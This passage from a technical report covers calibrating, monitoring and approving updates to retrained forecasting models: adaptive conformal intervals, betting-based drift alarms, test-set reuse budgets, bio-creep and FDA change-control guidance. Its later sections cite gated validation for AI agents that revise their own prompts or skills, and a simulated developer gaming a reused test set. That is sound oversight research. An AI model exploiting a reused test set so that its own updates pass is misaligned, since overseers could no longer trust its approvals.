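This argument does not depend on the data or the model, so the operator can retrain the network after every step, and the residuals that set the width can even come from training data. In practice, a finite interval can replace an infinite one if it contains every possible value, as the range from zero to full capacity does for a generator's output.

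### What the long-run average allows

A guarantee of long-run average coverage is much weaker than a guarantee of coverage at each forecast. A method that repeatedly issued nine infinitely wide intervals followed by an empty one would have exactly 90% coverage in the long run, but its intervals would give the user no information.

ACI comes close to this if the step size is too large. With $\gamma=1$, a miss at $\alpha_t=0.1$ lowers $\alpha_t$ to −0.8, and the next eight intervals are infinitely wide. Yet the bound is tighter than before, with a possible gap of only 0.0019 after 1,000 steps, so the formula alone isn't enough to choose $\gamma$. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 because it kept $\alpha_t$ fairly stable while still letting it follow changes in the data.

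Misses can also cluster. *Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026) applies the same sum to a short window and finds that the excess share of misses over $w$ steps equals the fall in $\alpha_t$ divided by $\gamma w$. With $\gamma=0.01$, a fall from 0.100 to 0.004 over 24 hours means half of that day's intervals missed. With the same $\gamma$, after a sudden change, ACI's intervals can miss 12 times in a row from $\alpha_t=0.1$ before one becomes infinitely wide. In the paper's wind-power example, which used a network without ACI, the intervals covered 90.2% of 1,000 outcomes overall but only 54.7% in selected 24-hour windows.

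No method can rule out such failures. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that finite intervals can't all have guaranteed coverage if the data may change arbitrarily, because an unforeseen change can move the outcome far outside an interval that is already fixed. Fang also distinguishes the observed miss rate from the probability of missing. If every interval has a 15% chance of missing, there is still about a 10% chance of seeing no more than 10 misses in 100. Fang's version of ACI therefore adds a margin for chance, plus a buffer, to the count of misses. With high probability, this keeps the average probability of missing since the start below the target at every moment, but the first intervals are infinitely wide. A similar guarantee over a recent window gives informative intervals only if the window is long.

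### Later methods and how they perform

Several later methods try to make ACI react faster without making it unstable. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run several step sizes side by side and combine them. Sanchela and Anand give more weight to misses that occurred during a bad spell and report better coverage within short windows on nine energy datasets.

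Other methods adjust the width directly. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), the next adjustment increases by 0.9 times the step size after a 90% interval misses the observed value, and decreases by 0.1 times the step size after a hit. With a step size of 1 °C, these changes are 0.9 °C and 0.1 °C.

When the network is retrained, the old residuals belong to versions no longer in use. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates all the residuals with each new model and keeps ACI's long-run coverage. Its fast formula is for kernel ridge regression, and no equally fast formula exists for neural networks.

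Some of the most relevant tests use regularly retrained networks to forecast electricity prices. *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) retrained four networks every day and combined their forecasts. It then applied a conformal correction, both with and without a controller that reacts to each miss and to the running total of past errors. The table gives the coverage of intervals meant to contain 80% of prices.

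| Market | Networks alone | With conformal correction | With correction and controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 75% | 78% | 80% |
| Northern Italy | 73% | 77% | 80% |
| Sardinia | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Sicily | 75% | 77% | 78% |

Daily retraining alone did not give correct coverage in any of these markets. With the corrections, a score that penalises both width and misses stayed stable or improved, so the better coverage did not come simply from wider intervals.

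Such a correction can restore average coverage but leave coverage low when prices are extreme. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) retrained a network every seven days to forecast hourly prices in Great Britain throughout 2025, and recalculated the conformal correction daily from the last 60 days of errors. This brought average coverage back to the 90% target. But in the 52 hours when the price exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour, coverage rose only from 12% to 19%, or from about 6 hours to 10.

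The correction failed there because it moved the limits by the same amount in every hour, whether or not a spike was likely. Combining the network with two other kinds of model raised coverage in those hours to 65% at the same average width. One of these was a random forest, which builds its forecasts from observed prices and so retained past spikes. An operator who cares about peaks should therefore look for a better model before adjusting the intervals further.

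Updating the model also keeps intervals narrow. Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026), in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, compared a linear model that weights all past data equally with one that gradually discounts old data. After abrupt changes in simulated data, both reached about 90% coverage when recent residuals counted more, but the intervals were 7.13 wide with equal weighting and 4.20 with discounting. On a stream of air-pollution measurements from Beijing, the difference in width was about 32%. The effect should carry over to neural networks, since an interval around an outdated forecast has to cover the forecast's error as well as the noise.

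Forgetting did not fully solve the coverage problem. On 731 days of bicycle rentals, the best practical method covered only 86% of outcomes. A method that needs less computation and adjusts a single threshold covered 77%, because it had too few steps to follow the trend.

### Late and missing labels

ACI adjusts its intervals based on whether earlier ones missed the true value, but a forecast for four days ahead can't be scored for four days. Meanwhile, the operator keeps issuing intervals that may have the same fault. When all the misses are counted, ACI overcorrects.

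If an operator makes hourly forecasts 96 hours ahead with $\gamma=0.01$, and the data change so much that every finite interval misses, the operator issues 107 bad intervals before $\alpha_t$ falls below zero. Once all their outcomes are known, $\alpha_t$ has dropped to about −0.86. Each hit raises it by only 0.001, so the intervals stay infinitely wide for another five weeks. Without the 96-hour delay, there would be 12 misses and then eight infinitely wide intervals.

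*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that coverage guarantees of this kind still hold if labels arrive up to $D$ rounds late, but with key constants $D$ times larger. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) limits overshoot by capping the step size at $0.5/D$, which is 0.033 for a delay of 15 rounds. This cap is a rule of thumb, not part of a proof. It should help after moderate changes, but not in the extreme example above, because a smaller step also slows the recovery. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether late feedback is still relevant to the period being forecast. Misses from four days ago are informative if they came from a lasting change, such as new heat pumps, but much less so if they came from a storm that has passed.

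If the operator skips the update when a label never arrives, the long-run average coverage is calculated from only the labelled cases. This does little harm if meters fail at random, but if they fail mainly in storms, when forecasts are also worst, true coverage can be well below the recorded figure.

### Alarms that can be read at any time

Adjusting the intervals can hide a failing model, so the operator also needs a test of whether the error has grown. An ordinary statistical test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if it is run once. If the operator runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each month's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is about 71%.

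Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a test that the operator can read after every new label. It has three parts:

1. From labelled examples collected before deployment, calculate an upper confidence limit on the model's old mean loss.
2. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower confidence limit on its mean loss since deployment. This limit has to be valid at all times simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance.

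For example, if the old mean loss is at most 0.048 and the tolerance is 0.010, the alarm sounds when the new mean loss is provably above 0.058. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$. The test ignores harmless changes. It remains valid if the new data keep drifting, as long as they are independent. The operator can also replace the old loss with a fixed limit, such as a mean loss promised to users.

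The loss must have an upper limit, as every assumption-free bound on a mean requires. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider such a limit reasonable for predicting rainfall but possibly not for financial losses.

### A small bet against the intervals

Many modern alarms work like a bet. The operator starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that each interval has at most a 10% chance of missing, whatever happened before. A hit multiplies the money by 0.9 and a miss multiplies it by 1.9. If the claim is true, the money can't grow on average, since $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times1.9=1$. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 100 units is then at most 1 in 100. The operator can therefore check as often as they like and raise an alarm at 100 units.

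Eight misses in a row would turn 1 unit into 170, and nine misses and 11 hits in the first 20 forecasts would turn it into 101. Either is enough to raise an alarm. The bet remains valid if the network is retrained between forecasts, as long as each interval is fixed before its outcome is known. An unlucky calibration set can also cause an alarm, even without drift.

The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. With these stakes, the money tends to shrink unless the miss rate is above about 14%. At a true rate of 13%, coverage is below the promised 90%, but the alarm would probably never sound. A test with smaller stakes would eventually detect this, though more slowly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same trade-off for its own test, in which the expected delay is longer when the increase in loss is smaller.

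A long good period also delays the alarm. From a fresh start, a miss rate of 20% would typically trigger it after about 100 forecasts. After 1,000 forecasts with exactly 10% misses, the money has shrunk to almost nothing, and a 20% miss rate would take about 800 forecasts to detect. One remedy is to start a new bet at every forecast and add up the proceeds. This weakens the guarantee because false alarms will eventually occur, but the average number of forecasts until the first one is at least the chosen threshold.

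The absence of an alarm is even less informative when ACI is running. ACI widens the intervals until the miss rate is back at 10%, so a bet on misses may win nothing, and raise no alarm, while the forecasts get steadily worse. An operator who uses ACI should also run an alarm on the forecast error itself and watch the width of the intervals.

### Betting on the size of the errors

Counting misses discards information because an error just inside the interval counts the same as no error. A conformal test martingale instead tracks the capital from a series of bets on where each new residual ranks among the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. If the bets favor high ranks, a run of unusually large residuals increases the capital.

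This alarm is faster but less selective. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that it reacts to any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones. In the medical spending data, it sounded even though the shift had made the cases easier to predict. Prinster and colleagues reweight the old residuals, as in weighted conformal prediction, so that mild changes in the inputs are less likely to set off the alarm. A second alarm monitors only the inputs. If both sound, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting. If only the main alarm sounds, the relation between inputs and outputs has probably changed.

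They tested the alarms on regression networks after the relation between inputs and outputs changed. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. "Ranks" is their reweighted method, and "misses" is the approach of Podkopaev and Ramdas applied to missed intervals.

| Dataset | Ranks, at most a 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Misses, same limit | Ranks, 20,000 cases on average to a false alarm | Misses, same average |
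|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Betting on ranks was at least three times faster under the strict limit, but the advantage mostly disappeared on two of the three datasets under the looser one. The networks were not updated during these tests. If a model keeps training, residuals from different versions are not comparable, so the operator has to collect new calibration residuals after each update before restarting this kind of alarm.

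All these alarms need labels except the one on inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with the aim of raising correct alarms sooner.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

Widening the intervals is the quickest response, and ACI does it automatically. It protects users while the operator looks for the cause, but it doesn't improve the forecasts and can't restore a proved limit on the error.

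If the forecasts are still good enough and only the interval width is wrong, recalibrating on recent labels is enough. If only the inputs have changed, the operator can reweight the old residuals and needs fewer new labels. If the relation between inputs and outputs has changed, retraining is better, because recalibration alone would leave a permanently wide interval around an outdated forecast. The retrained network then needs fresh calibration and, if the operator has promised a proved bound, a new check of that bound.

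Falling back to an older version makes sense if the last update caused the problem. To check, the operator can compare the two versions' errors on the same recent cases, excluding any that either was trained on. If the older version has clearly smaller errors, it should go back into service. If both have large errors, the data have changed and going back won't help, unless conditions have returned to those the older version was trained on, such as last winter's.

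An operator should stop using the model when the inputs lie outside every region where the operator has tested it or proved its error bounds, when labels have stopped arriving, or when an interval that keeps its stated coverage is too wide to support a decision. A grid operator would then switch to a simpler forecast and keep more reserve power available.

After any of these steps, the alarm starts again from 1 unit. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so an alarm with a 1% limit could have up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm over ten runs. An operator who expects to restart every month should set a stricter limit from the start.

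## Approving a long series of updates on limited test data

An operator who updates a model every month must decide each time whether to release the new version. If that decision relies on a bound on mean loss, it requires a test set, and labelled examples are often too scarce to collect a new one for each update. But when developers reuse a test set, they can gradually fit their models to its chance patterns, even if they learn only whether each version passed.

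Feng and colleagues simulated a bad case in which a developer tested 50 changes to a classifier on the same 100 examples. The classifier was the best possible at the start, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change passed, and made further changes in the same direction when one did. Each test had a false-approval rate of 10%, but at least one worse model passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the classifier's ranking score had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The simulated developer was trying to exploit the test set, so ordinary teams should do less damage.

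Choosing the best of several versions also inflates its test result. In an illustrative example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a team compares 50 candidates on the same 200 cases. The winner scores 92% on those cases and 86% on 200 unused ones.

### How many examples a series needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that allows for this. For $n$ independent losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the measured mean falls below the true mean by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

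$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is $\ln 20/0.005 = 599.1$, so one model needs 600 examples.

If an operator tests $M$ models on the same examples, the chance that at least one measurement fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. Giving each model a failure probability of $\delta/M$ keeps the total within $\delta$, and the formula becomes

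$$n = \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 20 versions fixed before anyone looks at the test set, $M=20$ and $n$ is 1,199.

When the developers see each result before building the next version, 20 is the wrong count. There are two possible second versions, one for each result of the first test, then four possible third versions, and so on. In total there are

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{19} = 2^{20}-1$$

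possible versions. Only 20 of them will ever exist, but the developers' data and methods determine all of them without reference to the test set. The formula therefore applies with $M=2^{20}$, and $n$ is 3,372. That is much cheaper than a fresh test set for every version, which would take $20\times1{,}199=23{,}980$ examples for the same overall confidence.

Extra confidence requires few additional examples, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. An operator who expects to use ten test sets over a model's lifetime, and wants to keep the chance of failure over all ten to 5%, can allow each one 0.5%. Each set then needs 3,833 examples instead of 3,372. Extra precision requires many more examples. Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.025 raises the requirement from 3,372 to 13,487.

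Squared error clipped at a ceiling $U$ requires $U^2$ times as many test examples as a loss between 0 and 1. With $U=4$, a series of 20 adaptive tests needs 53,948 examples to keep the allowance for sampling error, $\varepsilon$, at 0.05. With 3,372 examples, $\varepsilon$ grows to 0.20. In both cases the bound applies only to the mean clipped error, which can be small even when some errors are very large.

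The scale of the loss also matters. If a load forecaster's typical error is 0.04 of a line's capacity, its squared error is about 0.0016, and an allowance of 0.05 would be about thirty times that. Mean absolute error is a better choice, since a limit of 0.04 plus 0.05 is still usable.

### Limiting what the developers learn

The count of $2^{20}$ applies when the developers learn only whether each version passed. If they also see the measured loss to two decimal places, each test has 101 possible results instead of two, and by the same argument they need about 18,100 examples.

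They can also learn less. When most versions fail, few histories are likely, and an operator can make the others impossible by replacing the test set after a certain number of approvals. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, and *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) use this idea for AI systems that revise their own prompts or skills. For up to 20 tests with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the counts are:

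| Approvals before a new test set | Possible versions | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,199 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 2,041 |
| 5 | 21,699 | 2,597 |
| No limit | 1,048,575 | 3,372 |

If a team replaces the test set after each approval, adaptive testing needs no more examples than testing versions fixed in advance. While a test set is in use, every earlier version tested on it must have failed, so only one history of results is possible at each step. But a team whose updates usually pass will need a new test set for almost every update.

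### A release test for machine learning

Software teams commonly run automatic pass/fail tests on every change to their code. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that does this for models. The user writes a condition about the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions that differ between them. For example, the new model might have to be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one. The user also sets the tolerance, the required confidence and the number of tests. The system then calculates how many labelled examples it needs, and raises an alarm when the test set is used up. Developers can then use the old test set for their own work.

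The system can hide all results from the developers, show them each pass or fail result, or require a new test set after the first pass. This table gives the number of examples needed for 32 tests at 99.99% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality.

| Condition | Tolerance | Results hidden | Pass or fail released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above a fixed limit | 0.05 | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| Accuracy above a fixed limit | 0.01 | 63,381 | 156,956 |
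| New model better than old | 0.05 | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| New model better than old | 0.01 | 267,385 | 641,684 |

Comparing two models takes about four times as many examples because the tolerance has to be split between the two estimates. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical for many teams, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds each. That many labels would be much harder to obtain if each one required a wind-tunnel test.

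Successive models usually agree, which saves many labels. If at most 10% of predictions differ, the difference in accuracy varies little from example to example, and a sharper inequality applies. With a tolerance of 0.01, this requires 29,000 examples if the results are hidden and 67,000 if they are released, about a tenth of the numbers in the last row. Only the examples on which the models disagree need labels, or 2,188 per new model.

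In a trial on eight successive models from a competition to detect emotions in text, Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 examples for a tolerance of 0.02. The 5,509 available were enough for the sharper method. Under all three conditions tried, the system kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth. Based on the development data, the developer would have preferred the eighth, but the test data supported the system's choice.

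### Comparing two regression models

Counting changed predictions doesn't help in regression, where an update moves almost every prediction slightly. The size of the change can help instead. If differential verification has proved that no prediction moves by more than $d$, then the absolute error on any example also changes by at most $d$. The differences lie between $-d$ and $d$, so

$$n = \frac{(2d)^2\ln(M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

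With $d=0.04$, a tolerance of 0.01 and 20 adaptive tests, this requires 540 test examples. Without the proof, the differences could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the test would need 337,174 examples. The proof must cover every input that could appear in the test set, and $d$ must refer to the same two versions that the test compares.

Without such a proof, the operator can estimate the spread of the differences from the test data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this that remains valid in finite samples. If the two versions' losses on 3,372 examples typically differ by about 0.03, the formula gives an allowance of about 0.013 for 20 adaptive tests, compared with 0.10 from Hoeffding's inequality. None of these papers reports a test of either calculation on a regression network, but both calculations rest on theorems that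 cover any loss with known limits.

### Spending the error budget more carefully

The operator divides the total failure probability $\delta$ among the possible tests. Dividing it equally wastes most of it on histories that are very unlikely to occur.

Feng and colleagues recover part of the waste by giving an approved version's share of the error budget to the tests that follow. This is safe because the budget limits the chance of making any false approval. A correct approval can't contribute to that chance, and after a false one, later false approvals don't count as further failures. Their best method also requires the developer to specify an update plan in advance, such as refitting the same model to all the data each month. The real versions usually stay close to the planned ones, so the test results for real and planned versions are strongly correlated, and the method can correct for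 far fewer effectively different versions.

In simulations with 800 test examples and 15 proposed updates, most of which were real improvements, dividing the budget equally led to two approvals on average. Passing the budget on raised the average to 4.5, and adding the written plan raised it to 5.5. All these methods kept the false-approval rate within 10% when the developer tried to overfit. The methods ranked the same, with smaller differences, on a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care 30 minutes ahead. That test also required the average prediction error to stay within 0.05 of zero. This requirement is close to a regression bound, but positive and negative errors can cancel in the average.

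A newer method, REUSE, doesn't need a fixed number of tests. Sun and colleagues give each comparison in round $t$, after $p$ approvals and with $K$ candidates per round, a failure probability of

$$\frac{\delta}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways the $p$ approvals could be distributed among the earlier rounds. In round 200, after three approvals and with one candidate per round, Hoeffding's inequality with this share requires about 6,100 examples for a tolerance of 0.05, compared with about 28,300 if all $2^{200}$ histories were counted. The method saves nothing in a short series. In round 20 it requires 3,782 examples, compared with 3,372 for a series whose length is fixed in advance.

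A test of REUSE used a language model to propose changes to a classifier of forest types, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. With 2,000 test examples, always keeping the best-scoring proposal led to 75 false approvals over 30 runs, about 19% of all approvals. REUSE led to none. It approved only 3.2 changes per run, compared with 13, but the final gain in accuracy was almost the same, at 7.02 percentage points against 7.04. Dividing the budget equally also avoided false approvals but gained only 2.35 points. So a strict test need not slow progress much if there are many proposals and some are large improvements, which is not the case for a utility that makes one small update a month.

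Some operators will prefer to collect fresh data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) freezes each candidate before collecting a new sample to test it, and divides the allowed probability of a bound failing among candidates and measures of performance. Dividing it among several measures requires few extra examples. If every version had to meet four separate bounds, the series of 20 adaptive tests would need 3,649 examples instead of 3,372.

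### When every update is acceptable but the model gets worse

Even error-free tests can miss a model's gradual decline if they compare each version only with the one before. Twelve monthly updates that each add 0.009 to the mean loss would all pass a limit of 0.01 per update, but together they would raise the loss by 0.108. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug may be slightly worse than the current one and still count as "not inferior", and the next drug is then compared with that weaker one.

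Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software. An update was allowed to lower sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) by up to 0.05 if it improved the other. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the two measures switched roles with each proposal. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version; specificity followed the same pattern.

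| What a new version has to match | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing proposals only with the latest version allowed the decline, and comparing them only with the original allowed later gains to be lost. Comparing them with every approved version avoided both problems but slowed progress a little when each proposal was a large improvement. In that case, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753, compared with 0.771 when proposals were compared only with the latest version.

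The budget in that policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps, so some will still occur over a long enough period. The policy also assumes that the ranking of versions stays fairly stable. When the simulated population changed so that better versions kept becoming worse ones, the policy ended with a model whose sensitivity was 0.633, while the original model would have had 0.773. No error budget protects against this, so an operator still needs alarms after release.

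A fixed bound on mean loss is already protected against bio-creep, because every version has to meet the same limit. A series of updates can use up the margin but can't go past it. However, a good average can hide a decline in one part of the data, such as winter nights. Hamm and Zhang therefore test every category separately. If each update may lower a category's score by $\eta$ relative to the current version, $k$ updates can lower it by $k\eta$. If the comparison is always with the original version, the total loss is at most

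$$\eta + 2\varepsilon,$$

however many updates pass, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in measuring a score. With $\eta=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ten updates can cost 0.20 under the first rule, even with perfect measurement, and 0.04 under the second. Comparing with the best level each category has reached gives the same protection for later gains, but it rejects more updates.

In experiments with language-model prompts, a rule that checked only the average score let a category drop badly at some point in 13 of 30 runs, even as the average rose. Comparing each category with its starting or best level prevented this in all 30 runs. The drops had disappeared by the final version, so an operator who inspected only that version would have missed them. The proof requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1, so it would also work for regression with a score of one minus a loss bounded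 between 0 and 1.

### What regulators ask for

The advance plans for software changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts from medical device makers are called predetermined change control plans. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out the evidence in detail:

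- The manufacturer keeps test data away from development, and explains how they will stay separate during retraining.
- It fixes the performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria beforehand.
- It compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one.
- If a version fails and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer records it and doesn't release that version.
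- It plans how to inform users and monitor the device after the update.

Comparing each update with two versions is a sensible defence against bio-creep, though it can miss a loss relative to the best version in between. The guidance also allows a new test if the cause of a failure turns out to be unrelated to the plan. A manufacturer who retests should count the second test against the error budget.

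The listed evidence is statistical and includes no formal proof about the network. Such a proof could still be useful for devices that update themselves. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, including continuous ones, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on them. A certified weight box would be a very precise boundary. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also suggest that their certified regions could serve as safety evidence for regulators. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may propose other approaches.

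European aviation rules are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance for two levels of machine learning systems, those that assist people and those that work with them. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the concept paper's second issue to March 2024 and lists a third issue and formal rulemaking for the period to 2027. The guidance appears to be written for models that developers train and freeze before approval, which would exclude learning in operation. An applicant should confirm this in the current issue before planning any updates in service.

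EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and deal with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Formal error bounds aren't among the main topics listed, but the specifications could still require them.

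### A release record

Whatever the regulator asks for, the operator needs a record that lets someone else check each decision. The example below is a record for a load forecaster tested for the seventh time on the same test set.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | November model, proposed to replace the October model |
| Bound | Mean absolute error of at most 0.10 of line capacity |
| Assumptions | Test examples are independent and come from current conditions; forecasts and demand lie between zero and capacity; developers see only pass or fail |
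| Data used | Test set B, with 3,372 examples kept out of training and tuning |
| Error budget | 5% for up to 20 tests on set B; seven tests used, 13 left |
| Result | Measured error 0.043, allowance 0.050, upper limit 0.093: pass |
| Check for slow decline | Error by season compared with the original version and with the best so far |
| Proved bounds | Output range still holds; certificate and verifier settings on file |
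| Rollback version | October model, with its weights, certificate and interval widths |

The 5% covers all 20 tests together, so the October model's limit remains valid as long as conditions haven't changed. The operator should also record rejected versions, because their tests used part of the budget too. The developers shouldn't see the measured error of 0.043 until the operator retires test set B, because the calculation assumes they know only that the version passed.
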